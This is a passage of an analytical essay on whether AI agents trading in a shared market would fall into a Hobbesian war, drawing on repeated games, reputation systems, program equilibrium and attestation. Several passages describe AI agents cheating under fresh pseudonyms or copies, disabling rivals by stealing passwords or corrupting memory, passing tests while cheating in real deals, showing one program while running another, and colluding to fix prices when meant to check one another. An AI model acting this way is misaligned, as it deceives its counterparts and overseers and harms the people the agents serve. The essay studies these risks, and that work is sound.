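This is an assurance game, as Vanderschraaf points out for the general case, and its payoffs strongly favour cooperation. If *p* is the probability that B uses grim trigger, A should use it too when 20*p* + 9(1 − *p*) is at least 12*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is at least 1/9. The threshold was one half in the one-off assurance game with the activation key. It is lower here because an agent that trusts the wrong partner loses a single unit, while one that trusts the right partner gains for ten rounds. This greatly weakens the argument that a few cheats can frighten everyone else into defecting.

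Repeated dealings keep the peace only while being betrayed does little harm. If the payoff for being betrayed is −100 instead of 0, the required probability rises from 11% to about 93%.

Constant defection by both sides is still an equilibrium in this table, however many rounds the agents expect. More generally, the folk theorem shows that repeated games can have many equilibria. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) gives a version for players who observe every past move. If they are patient enough, any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce arises in some equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. This version excludes borderline cases and requires a technical condition.

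In the parts swap, an agent can always secure 1 by keeping its own part, so patient agents can sustain any feasible pair of averages above 1, including unfair ones. Suppose A cheats in every third round and B tolerates it. A then averages about 2.33 and B about 1.33. If A would answer any resistance with permanent war, B does best to keep tolerating the cheating, because it would average less in the war.

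The theorem therefore shows that peace is possible among self-interested agents with no enforcer, but not that they will reach it. Vanderschraaf credits the philosopher Brian Skyrms with seeing that this weakens Hobbes's reply to the Foole, because Hobbes wanted to prove that keeping covenants must be rational, not just that it can be. The Foole should still cheat if he lives among people who mostly cheat, or exploit his neighbors if they cooperate whatever he does. Hobbes assumes without argument that the Foole lives among people who reward those who keep covenants and punish those who break them.

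Axelrod does describe how such a community could begin. A lone cooperator among defectors only loses, but a small cluster can prosper if its members deal with one another often enough. With the totals in the table, agents that use grim trigger earn more than the defectors around them once more than one in eleven of their partners also use it. This is encouraging if developers could seed a population with such agents, but it doesn't show what would happen in a population already settled into the lopsided arrangement between A and B.

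If agents know which round is the last, cooperation still unravels backwards from that round, as it did in the models of Kavka and Hampton. Vanderschraaf adds that this happens only if the limit is common knowledge. Agents that know roughly when a marketplace will close, but are unsure what the others know, may keep cooperating. Publishing the closing date would remove that uncertainty and could make them worse off.

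### When partners change

The argument so far assumes that the same two agents deal with each other for a long time, but in a market an agent may cheat a partner it will hardly ever meet again. Suppose 300 purchasing agents each make one deal a week with a partner drawn at random, and the market has a 99% chance of surviving each week. Each agent will then make 99 more deals on average, but only about a third of a deal with any particular partner. An agent that cheats gains 1, and its expected loss is about a third if only the victim retaliates and 99 if everyone does.

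In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) showed two ways a community can make the larger threat real. The first uses labels, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which the community updates by fixed rules after each deal. With labels, the community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome. The second, which economists call contagion, requires no information beyond each agent's own experience. Every agent cooperates until someone defects against it, and then defects against everybody. Defection spreads from the victim of a cheat to its next partner, and from partner to partner until it reaches the original cheat. In the market of 300, it would reach nearly everyone within about ten weeks.

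Relying on contagion is alarming because it deters cheating with the threat of wrecking the market. A version that restarts cooperation from time to time can survive rare accidents, but not agents that always defect. Wolitzky reports a theorem that he proved with Takuo Sugaya for markets in which agents cannot recognise one another. If each agent has some fixed chance, however small, of being a constant defector, then in a large enough population average payoffs fall almost to the level of universal defection, no matter how patient the other agents are. One more defector among many makes almost no difference to how the population behaves, so a normal agent could copy the constant defectors without bringing on much extra punishment. Only a strategy that already defects nearly all the time does as well as copying them.

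Letting agents recognise one another does not solve the problem if each pair meets rarely. An agent learns about only one partner from each deal, so keeping track of 300 takes hundreds of deals, and punishment that comes so late deters nobody. Gossip does help. If partners can tell each other before a deal what they think of every other member, information spreads fast enough for cooperation to return under fairly mild conditions. Software is well suited to this because sending 300 ratings takes very little computation.

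For reputation to keep the peace, gossip has to reach the right agents, and they have to agree on what it means. Vanderschraaf (2007), in *Covenants and reputations*, finds that reputation alone can enforce covenants only where the community has some way to make it common knowledge whom to trust. Otherwise an agent that refuses to deal with a cheat may look like a cheat itself to anyone who doesn't know about the first offence.

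### Names that cost nothing

Fear of a bad reputation deters only an agent that cannot escape its reputation. Vanderschraaf's Invisible Foole has the ring from Plato's *Republic* that makes its wearer invisible, and the ring also lets him impersonate other people. He makes a covenant under someone else's name, takes the benefit and vanishes. Vanderschraaf notes that ordinary criminals come close to this with a mask or a stolen card number. One answer he considers is that victims who cannot find the culprit might stop keeping their covenants with anyone, so the Foole would lose along with everyone else.

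In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) modelled how such invisibility harms a community. Players meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, and after each round a share *α* of them leaves and is replaced by newcomers. Anyone can look up the record of any name. If names are permanent, full cooperation can be sustained when *α* is at most one half, which is again the grim trigger condition. But if names are free, a player can cheat, take a new name and be treated as a newcomer.

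The community could respond to a single defection by having everyone defect forever. Players can't escape that punishment by changing their names, but one mistake or one malicious player is enough to trigger it. A more robust convention is for newcomers to cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them in return. A player that cheats and then changes its name has to go through this treatment again.

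Dues keep the peace even when players can easily take new names, but they also fall on honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does appreciably better in a large population where players make occasional mistakes and the share leaving each round, *α*, is below 0.3. The community loses a share *α*/(2 − *α*) of the gains from cooperation, which rises from about 5% when a tenth of the players leave each round to 14% when a quarter do.

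The model's designers analysed renaming, which is at least as easy for a program that can open its own accounts. They did not have to consider copying, which is harder to handle. An owner can run a hundred copies of one agent under a hundred names, have them trade with one another until all have good records, and then cheat with one copy at a time. The dues don't deter this if the owner's copies pay them to each other. A copy also doesn't "perish" when others cast it out, because the remaining 99 carry on with the same goal. Other agents could treat all the copies as one agent and refuse to deal with any of them. This restores the threat, but it also punishes honest owners who happen to use the same AI model.

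An agent reset to an earlier saved state forgets who cheated it, so a partner that knows about the reset can cheat it again. Records kept outside the agent would solve this, but an owner could still put a new model behind an old account, and the good record would then describe an agent that no longer exists.

Friedman and Resnick suggest two remedies. The first is an entry fee for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats also keeps out poor honest players. They prefer the second, a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary certifies one name per person in each marketplace, using a cryptographic signature that prevents even the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom. Using such a name is optional, but other players don't trust anyone without one. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to certify the owner, and every copy would have to trade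 under the owner's one name.

### When the victim cannot strike back

Axelrod's analysis assumes that no player can eliminate another or run away. Hobbes assumes instead that anyone can kill anyone. The following calculation is a made-up illustration of how much this difference matters, and it does not come from any of the works above.

Keep the payoffs of the parts swap, and suppose that a defection is now a first strike. It pays the attacker 3 in the first round, as before. With probability *k* it also disables the victim for good, and the attacker then earns 2 in every later round, perhaps because it takes over the victim's customers. Otherwise the victim retaliates and both earn 1 per round. The attacker's average in later rounds is 2*k* + (1 − *k*), or 1 + *k*, so peace is at least as good as attacking when

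2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*(1 + *k*)/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

*δ* ≥ 1/(2 − *k*).

| Chance that a strike disables the victim (*k*) | Lowest continuation probability for peace | Expected further rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | no finite number |

At *k* = 0 this is ordinary grim trigger. At *k* = 1 the attacker gets 3 and then the same 2 per round as under peace, so attacking is better in any relationship that might ever end. Repetition deters attack through the threat of retaliation, so it protects only those who would survive to retaliate. The condition is also optimistic, because it assumes that each side is certain the other will not strike first. Any doubt about that makes an early strike more attractive, which is Hobbes's argument from diffidence.

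The result depends on what the attacker earns afterwards. If bystanders refuse to deal with an agent that has destroyed another, so that it earns only 1 per round after a successful strike, the threshold drops back to one half for every value of *k*. Kavka argues that an attacker makes himself the next target, which has the same effect. The Hobbesian reply is therefore strongest where there are only two parties, where the attacker can disable everyone at once, or where nobody can tell who attacked.

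An AI agent could disable a rival by stealing its passwords, getting its account closed or corrupting its stored memory. How often the damage is permanent depends partly on the owners. Agents are easy to copy, which makes them hard to hold to account but also hard to disable permanently. An agent with a recent backup and an owner who checks on it can be back at work the next day, so its *k* may be close to zero.

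### What the agents would have to be like

Axelrod's players must recognise one another and remember how their earlier dealings went. AI agents therefore need names that outlast a single deal and are hard to replace, and records that survive a reset. They must also take later deals into account when they choose what to do now. An LLM agent has no built-in reason to follow the calculation behind grim trigger, and only experiments can show how much, if at all, such agents respond to repetition and reputation.

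For repeated dealings to keep the peace, others must be able to see what an agent did. Hobbes thought that even people of goodwill may disagree about whether someone did a thing and whether it broke the rules, so he made it a law of nature that people in a dispute submit to an arbitrator with no stake in the outcome. Wolitzky describes evidence of similar trouble on eBay, where in 2006 and 2007 sellers answered bad ratings from buyers with bad ratings of their own, which gave cheated buyers a reason to keep quiet. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers bad ratings. Agents that all rate one another would have the same weakness, and copies of the same agent could add to it by vouching for each other.

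Repeated dealings also keep the peace only if victims can survive attacks or bystanders can trace them. Among the purchasing agents in the shared warehouse, this is true of only some offences. If an agent takes payment and ships nothing, the victim knows its name, is still in business and can warn several hundred others. If an agent ties up a competitor's stock with orders it later cancels, the orders are on record, though the agent can say that its plans changed. But if an agent floods the ordering system through throwaway accounts just when a competitor needs it, the other agents don't know whom to refuse to deal with afterwards.

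## The case that transparency and binding commitments keep the peace

Reputation restrains only agents that others can identify and will meet again. Software may offer another way out of Hobbes's problem, even for strangers who deal only once. An agent could show its program to the other side, or hand its decision to a mechanism that it cannot later override.

Such methods range from plain talk, which commits nobody, to contracts that carry themselves out.

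### Talk that binds nobody

Economists call messages cheap talk if sending them does not directly affect the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) asked whether cheap talk can stop an arms race that starts from fear. In their model, two players each decide whether to arm without knowing the other's type. Nearly all types prefer that nobody arms, but will arm if they expect the other side to. A rare type always arms. For some distributions of types, fear of the rare type makes everyone arm, through the same kind of unravelling as in Schaefer and Sohn's model.

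Every player is better off if the other side stays unarmed, so every player seems to have a reason to claim to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström show, using an example with three types of player, that talk can still carry information. A very tough player always arms. A normal player arms only if it is almost sure that the other will. A fairly tough player wants to do whatever the other side is most likely to do, so it has the most to lose from guessing wrong.

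In this equilibrium, very tough and normal players both say "I am a dove", because this makes the other side least likely to arm. Fairly tough players say "I am a hawk". That makes the other side more likely to arm, but it removes any doubt about what the other side will do, which matters more to them. When both players have said "dove", each knows that the other is not fairly tough. The only remaining danger is that the other is very tough, and if that type is rare enough, a normal player can stay unarmed. In the full model, with a continuous range of types, talk can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

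Talk has this effect only if the players listen, and there is always another equilibrium in which they ignore every message. It also works only against diffidence, the second of the three causes of quarrel that open Baliga and Sjöström's later survey, *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011). In a prisoner's dilemma, or where striking first brings a large advantage, there is no misunderstanding for talk to clear up. Baliga and Sjöström's example of insincere talk is the 1935 naval accord, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one. Hitler signed it without intending to keep it.

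Talk could help the purchasing agents in the parts swap with the activation key, which is an assurance game. Without the key, talk would not help, because an LLM can easily write friendly messages, and an agent that planned to keep its part would write the same ones as an agent that planned to hand it over.

### Programs that read each other

Words fail in a prisoner's dilemma because they don't bind the speaker. If the agents exchange their programs instead, each can see the code that will choose the other's move. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit this idea to J. V. Howard, who published it in 1988. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave it its standard form. Each player submits a program to a shared computer, and the programs can read one another's text before choosing their moves. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no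 player gains by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs.

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma has two lines:

- If the other program's text is the same as this one, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

Suppose agents A and B both submit the same program for the parts swap without the key, and it ships its agent's part only if the other agent's program has identical text. Both ship, and each gets 2. If B submits a different program, A's program keeps A's part, so B gets at most 1. Neither agent can gain by changing its program, even though they meet only once and nobody punishes anyone afterwards. In the ordinary game, B can switch to defecting while A goes on cooperating, but here any change to B's program also makes A's program keep its part.

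The program is fragile, though. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, points out that adding a comment to one of two such programs makes both defect, even though the comment has no effect on how the program runs. Several hundred manufacturers that buy software from different suppliers would have to agree on every character of the program beforehand. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, because always defecting is the best response to a program that always defects.

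### Cooperation by proof

A sturdier program would examine what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) develops this approach with FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version with limited resources called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which searches only for proofs of up to *k* characters.

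No program can exploit DUPOC, because DUPOC ships only after it finds a proof that the other program will ship, and a sound proof system proves only true statements.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. This is hard to foresee because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and the program would defect.

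The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic by which a proof system that can prove "if there is a proof of C, then C is true" can also prove C. Let C be the statement that both copies ship. The argument below leaves out the limit on length.

1. Logicians know how to construct a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if there is a proof of S, both copies ship".
2. Suppose there is a proof of S. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that this proof exists. Combined with S, that gives a proof that both copies ship.
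3. By their code, the copies ship once such a proof is available. So if there is a proof of S, both copies ship.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is exactly what S states, so steps 2 and 3 amount to a proof of S.
5. S therefore has a proof, and by step 3 both copies ship.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states in its derivation for FairBot that inferring a statement is true from a proof of it requires the proof system to be sound.

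Two DUPOCs thus cooperate because of a self-fulfilling prediction of peace. In Hobbes's state of nature, a prediction of war fulfills itself in the same way, and programs can fall into that trap too. CUPOD, which stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection", ships its part unless it can prove that the other program will keep its own part instead of shipping it. Although CUPOD looks kinder than DUPOC and never exploits anyone, two CUPODs that read each other's code both defect, because the argument above also works with "both copies defect" in place of "both copies ship". A later paper, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), proves that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC keeps its part and CUPOD ships. Cooperating by default is therefore a bad policy for a program whose code strangers can read. Critch and colleagues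 advise institutions that expect to reveal their inner workings to consider moving to a DUPOC-like policy before they do so.

DUPOC also cooperates with many programs that look nothing like it, as long as it can verify their cooperation within its limit. If an agent's code is too tangled to verify within that limit, DUPOC defects, even if the agent would have cooperated. The search is also slow, because going through all possible proofs in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues answer that a program could try a known proof first, such as the one for two DUPOCs, and finish in a fraction of a second. This helps with familiar designs, but not much with unfamiliar programs.

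### Cooperation by simulation

Running the other program is often easier than proving things about it. But if each program runs the other to predict its action, the simulations nest inside one another forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that has a small probability *ε* of cooperating immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result.

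When two copies with *ε* = 0.05 play each other, A's program will probably simulate B's, which will probably simulate A's, and so on, but at each level there is a 5% chance that the program ships without simulating. The chain ends after 19 simulations on average. The last program ships, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated, so both agents ship every time.

If B instead submits a program that always defects, A's program ships only 5% of the time. B then gets 3 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95 = 1.10, well below 2. For any *ε* the defector gets 1 + 2*ε*, so defecting brings no gain as long as *ε* is at most one half. This is the same condition as for grim trigger, with the chance of a further simulation, 1 − *ε*, in place of the continuation probability. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes this connection, treating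 such a program as simulating a repeated game. Two strangers can therefore get some of the benefits of a long relationship from a single encounter.

Unlike DUPOC, the simulating program loses a little to programs that always defect, but it needs no formal logic. Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that it and proof-based programs cooperate with each other, so agents would not all have to adopt the same method.

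The simple version scales poorly to larger groups. With three agents, each program must simulate two others, so at *ε* = 0.05 each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, and the tenth level alone contains about 600 simulations. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extends the method to three or more players, but it also proves that without a shared source of randomness the method cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

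### Mediators and contracts

Agents that cannot read each other's code could still bind themselves through a mediator, a third party that they may authorise to move for them and that follows a published rule. For the parts swap, the rule could be to ship both parts if both agents sign up, and to keep an agent's part if it signs up alone. If the other agent has signed up, an agent gets 2 by signing up and at most 1 by staying out. If the other agent has stayed out, signing up does no harm, because the mediator then makes the agent's best move anyway.

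A contract lets agents choose their own moves but attaches payments to those moves, and it binds everyone who signs. Suppose an agent that withholds its part after the other has shipped must pay the other 1.5. Cheating then brings 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 from an honest swap. An agent that ships to a cheat also ends up with 1.5, more than the 1 it would get by withholding its part. Shipping is now better whatever the other agent does.

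Only experiments can show how well LLM agents use either device. Both also depend on the mediator following its rule and on somebody collecting the payment.

### When language models read and write the programs

Before LLMs, programs were poor at reading one another's code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes an open 2013 tournament in which every entry received its opponent's source code. The top three entries played at random without using the code.

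LLMs are much better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave a range of models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right for 88% of the strategies after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and for 84% after they scrambled every name in the code.

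Whether 88% is good enough depends on the stakes. It would be enough for the swap with the activation key, but not if the payoff from being betrayed were −10, because an agent would then have to be about 92% sure that the other won't betray it. The models tested came out in 2024 and 2025, so current ones probably do better, but a hostile author can write code to mislead a reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and in each stage the programs played ten rounds of a game. After each stage, each copy saw the other's program and the results, and wrote a new program. The researchers told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

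The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The models kept adapting to each other, but they increasingly wrote programs that responded to the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, they moved towards simple variants of tit for tat. These agents could have relied on transparency, but they mostly relied on reciprocity, which was possible because each game lasted ten rounds. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about strangers who deal with each other only once, for whom transparency matters most.

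The researchers also calculated which kind of agent would spread if successful kinds multiplied. Readable code did not by itself ensure that cooperative agents would win. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive agents, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and each loses two points when the other takes a coin of its colour. The plain payoff-maximisers took over that game whatever the starting mix.

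Glass replaces code with plain language. In his game, one player alone decides whether to split a sum of money or keep it all. Each player's strategy is a short public document, and an LLM determines whether the decider's document implies sharing, given the recipient's document. The winner among nine strategies was "Mirror", which shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. Always keeping the money came last, and always sharing came second to last. When two other models judged the same pairings, their verdicts matched the first model's in more than 96% of cases.

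Part of this cooperation came from the judge. When Mirror meets Mirror, the text fits mutual sharing and mutual taking equally well, and the LLM judge chose sharing. It also carried out every strategy as written, so nobody could publish Mirror and then take the money.

### Is the code shown the code that runs?

Outside such experiments, an owner can show one program and run another. With LLM agents, even an honest owner has little to show, because nobody can read a model's policy off its billions of weights. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this problem by having the model write a short program that then plays in its place. That could work for a parts swap, but it would be much harder for open-ended work, such as renegotiating a late delivery, where the model has to decide as it goes.

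Suppose each of two agents could replace any program it might submit with another that looks the same to the other side but makes whatever move the agent likes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the pure-strategy equilibria (those that involve no chance) would then lead to exactly the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. In the parts swap without the key, nobody ships. Testing an agent before dealing with it does not remove the problem if the agent can tell tests from real deals, because it can pass every test and cheat afterwards.

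Partial transparency can be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations drawn from eight programs that received imperfect signals about their opponents. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed. In one set of runs, a program cooperated only if it assigned at least 80% probability to its opponent being one it was willing to cooperate with. When the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required certainty instead, cooperation depended on full transparency.

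The exact threshold deserves little weight, because it depends on the eight programs and on how the researchers settled a few match-ups whose outcomes depend on an unsolved problem in logic. The signals always came from the program that actually played, so the simulations indicate how much true information agents need but don't test whether they can get it.

Attestation is one way for an agent to prove which program it is running. A chip signs a statement identifying the program, using a key that the chip's owner cannot reach. This can prove that an agent runs a particular file of weights under particular instructions, but not what those weights will do. Attestation therefore suits Tennenholtz's copy-checking program well, because comparing two files requires no understanding of either. Two agents built on the same model could each confirm that the other is a copy, but they would still need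 a reason to expect copies of this model to treat each other well.

### Binding threats

Being able to commit also makes threats more effective. Tennenholtz proves a version of the folk theorem for program equilibria, so they can also sustain unfair bargains, even between agents that deal only once.

Suppose an agent submits a demanding program, which ships its part with probability 0.51 if the other program is certain to ship, and otherwise keeps it. A yielding program is certain to ship its part to any program that ships with a probability of at least 0.51.

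| | B yields | B demands |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 2, 2 | 1.02, 2.49 |
| A demands | 2.49, 1.02 | 1, 1 |

This is the game of chicken. If A can publish its demand first and cannot withdraw it, B does best to yield, and A takes nearly all the gains from trade. Each agent therefore wants to commit first. If both demand, the deal fails, even though each can read the other's program perfectly and both would gain from a swap. An agent also loses little by holding out, because yielding brings only 0.02 more than a failed deal.

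DUPOC defends against such demands. It ships only if the other program is certain to ship, so a demanding program gains nothing beyond the 1 it already had. But this protects an agent only if the other side knows, before making its own commitment, that the agent runs DUPOC.

Agents could make more destructive threats outside the parts swap. An agent might threaten to flood the ordering system, harming itself in the process, unless a competitor gives up its place in the queue. The competitor could ignore this threat from a human manager, since carrying it out would hurt the manager too, but it would be unwise to ignore the same threat from a program that nobody can stop.

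Commitments can clash even when no agent is greedy. In Glass's tournament, one strategy refused to share with anyone who was generous to exploiters, because that helps exploiters survive. Another refused to share with anyone who would take from the unconditionally generous. Both were meant to support cooperation and punish selfishness, but each classed the other as an offender, so they took from each other every time.

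Peace among agents may also be bad for the people they work for. Duclaux and colleagues count cooperation as collusion when the agents are supposed to check one another, and more transparency made such cooperation easier to sustain. Purchasing agents that can read each other's code could use that ability to fix prices as easily as to swap parts.

### Is the guarantor a common power?

A follower of Hobbes can reply that transparency and binding commitments still depend on an enforcer, because somebody has to guarantee that the published program is the one that runs and that its output takes effect. If a hosting company, a chip maker or a court does this, the agents have a common power over them and have already left the state of nature.

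Tennenholtz writes that the shared computer is "only the tool to run the players' programs" and need not be the authority that carries out their moves. Something else must then guarantee that each program's output is carried out. If A's program outputs "ship" and A's owner can still leave the part on the shelf, the agents are back in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

Critch and colleagues describe an arrangement without a third party. Two institutions inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, and find that each will cooperate once it knows that the other will. They then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement triggers the policies that both already have, though it is not a contract and adds no means of enforcement. So cooperation does not logically require an enforcer, provided that neither side can fake what the inspectors see or change it after they leave.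 An institution's culture takes years to change, so the inspectors' findings stay useful for a while. But an owner can replace an AI agent's model in seconds, so somebody would have to keep monitoring the agent until it acts.

The Hobbesian reply seems mostly right. Where they apply, attestation and automatic contracts make breaking an agreement unprofitable or impossible, which is what a common power does. But this power is narrow. A host that runs programs as their owners wrote them does not choose the rules, decide who is in the right or seize anyone's goods, and agents that dislike its terms can go elsewhere. If such a host can make strangers keep their agreements, Hobbes was wrong that the power enforcing covenants must be absolute, though he was right that covenants need enforcement.

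The agents would still have to trust the guarantor. A host can read every program it runs and could favour one customer, and a chip maker could sign false statements. Using several hosts or chip makers that check one another would reduce this risk, but it would also add more parts that could fail.

A narrow guarantor also protects only those who come to it. A parts swap needs two willing agents, so one that refuses to show its program only loses the trade. But an agent that floods the ordering system through throwaway accounts, like Hobbes's invader, never asks for a covenant. Reading programs and signing contracts will not stop that agent unless whoever runs the ordering system rejects requests from accounts that nobody vouches for.

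## The case that the outcome depends on how the agents are made

Whoever built the agent that floods the ordering system through throwaway accounts could have built it differently, so whether a population of agents ends up at war may depend on the choices of their developers and owners.

### Rousseau's objection

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, writing a century after Hobbes, imagined the state of nature as a forest of solitary wanderers who seldom met and had little to fight over when they did. He thought Hobbes had overlooked the option of walking away. If someone drives a man from one tree, the man can go to another. Anyone who wants to enslave him has to watch him constantly to keep him from escaping. On this view, people can oppress one another only once they depend on one another.

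Rousseau also thought that Hobbes mistook the products of society for human nature. People who hardly know one another have no use for esteem, so they do not fight over it. They also feel pity, which restrains them where there are no laws.

Adding an exit to Moehler's assurance game shows how much the option to leave can matter. His payoffs were 4 for mutual peace, 3 for attacking a peaceful player, 0 for mutual attack and −2 for staying peaceful under attack. In this extension, which is not Moehler's, a player can also stay away from everyone and get *e* for certain. If the other player keeps the peace with probability *p*, keeping the peace is worth 6*p* − 2 and attacking is worth 3*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 2/3, where both are worth 2.

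If *e* is at least 2, attacking is never the best choice. A player does best to keep the peace if *p* is at least (*e* + 2)/6 and to leave otherwise. If *e* is between 0 and 2, some frightened players may still attack, but a war of all against all is no longer an equilibrium, because each player would rather leave than fight for nothing. Distrust then leaves the players isolated and poorer than they could be, but not violent.

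The parts swap already has an exit of this kind, since an agent that keeps its part always has at least 1. In the worst case, nobody trades. The shared warehouse is harder to leave, because other agents can tie up stock that an agent needs even if it never deals with them.

An agent's owner largely decides how good its exit is. The owner can let it report that it failed to find a part, or keep a long-term supplier as a fallback. An owner who forbids failure puts the agent in the same position as either of Eggers's two starving people with one meal between them. Exits can also get worse over time. Pulling an agent out of the market costs a manufacturer far more after it has closed its human purchasing department.

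Rousseau's point about social vices applies only partly to LLM agents. An LLM learns from the writing of people who lived in society, so unlike Rousseau's innocent wanderer, it starts with plenty of material about pride, bluffing and revenge, as well as pity and forgiveness. Developers then shape its dispositions by training it to favour some of this material over the rest.

### The argument that learning agents are Hobbesian

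William Long's Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Escaping the State of Nature*, argues that Hobbes's account of human nature fits AI "remarkably well". Long bases this on six of Hobbes's claims about people: they are purely material, causes fully determine their actions, no morality binds them in the state of nature, they rationally pursue their own interest, they are individuals before they are members of any group, and they are roughly equal in ability.

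Every computer program is material, and causes determine what it does, apart from the random moves that learning programs make to explore. Neither fact gives a reason to expect war, because both are as true of a program that always ships its part as of one that never does.

Long argued that computers have nothing like a conscience. This was true of the simple programs in his experiment, which processed only positions, moves and points. Developers now train LLMs on standards of honesty and fairness. The training may fail when there is money to be made, but one can no longer assume that any given machine lacks moral standards.

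Of the six, self-interest matters most to the prediction of war. Long has in mind the standard case in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with numerical rewards, where each agent maximises its own reward. But the designer writes the reward, and could make each agent in the parts swap without the key add *w* times the other side's payoff to its own. If the other agent ships, shipping is then worth 2 + 2*w* and keeping the part is worth 3. If the other agent keeps its part, shipping is worth 3*w* and keeping is worth 1 + *w*. In both cases, shipping is at least as good as keeping when *w* is at least 1/2.

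So an agent that cares half as much about the other side's payoff as about its own can ship without trusting anyone. It is also easy to exploit, because it keeps shipping to agents that cheat.

On equality and individualism, Long notes that agents can run identical code and have no families to hold them together. However, copies that work for one owner towards one goal may have more in common than any family. They become separate individuals in Hobbes's sense when they work for different owners with different interests. Long concedes that passions such as vainglory and benevolence, which matter a good deal to Hobbes, have no obvious counterpart in reinforcement learning, but he thinks programmers could add them.

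Long also tested the comparison with a game in which four learning programs move around a four-by-four grid and claim the squares they cross. On its turn, a program earns one point for each square it holds. If it invades another program's square, it earns 10 points and the invaded program loses 25. In the first runs, ordinary learners invaded one another regularly and hardly outscored programs that moved at random. In later runs their scores improved, but slowly and unsteadily.

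He then made three changes, and invasions fell to zero. Each program learned from its own moves and from the others' moves as if it had made them itself. The programs could vote to defer to a sovereign, and a majority vote bound all of them. The sovereign gave every program a bonus when the vote passed.

This supports Hobbes's remedy less than it seems to. After a successful vote, the rules allow agents only to defer until the next vote, so invasion is impossible and the sovereign never has to catch or punish anyone. Long tested the three changes only together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

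The war in the game also depends partly on the game's design. Long estimated the payoffs in 15 runs, and about two thirds of the runs were assurance games. He notes that a larger reward for invading, relative to the penalty for being invaded, can produce a prisoner's dilemma instead. The ordinary learners treat one another as part of the environment and form no view of anyone's intentions, so they do not fight out of diffidence. Their invasions show a limit of that learning method more than they confirm Hobbes's psychology.

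### Hobbes's premises one at a time

Hobbes's argument needs more specific premises than Long's six, and each of them could turn out differently for AI agents.

Agents are only roughly equal in vulnerability today, because even those that run on the same model get unequal protection from their owners. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that predictions about how defenders will fare assume that companies invest in defence. It adds that an attacker who invests something has the advantage over a defender who invests nothing. Among the purchasing agents, those with careless owners would be easy to attack.

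More inequality would not necessarily mean more war. Hobbes's war starts because everyone has some hope of winning, and an agent with no hope may give way. But the best-equipped agents would then dominate the others, which is not what the developers of peaceful agents want. Good basic protection for every agent would be a better way to change this premise, since it leaves the agents equal and gives each less to fear.

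Scarcity depends a good deal on how owners phrase the goals they give their agents. An agent told to buy 400 valves by Friday stops competing once it has them. An agent told to buy as many as possible never stops, and one told to get more than a rival is in a zero-sum game no matter how many valves there are. Owners can therefore avoid some conflicts by setting goals that an agent can complete, but not all of them, because three factories may each need the last 400 valves.

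In Hobbes, fear of death drives people to strike first, but it is also one of the passions that incline them to make peace. A program with a recent backup has much less to lose from an attack. In the swap with the activation key, where a betrayed agent loses *L*, a modest agent holds back once the hostile share of the population exceeds 1/(2 + *L*). If a backup reduces *L* from 100 to 0, that threshold rises from 1 in 102 to one half.

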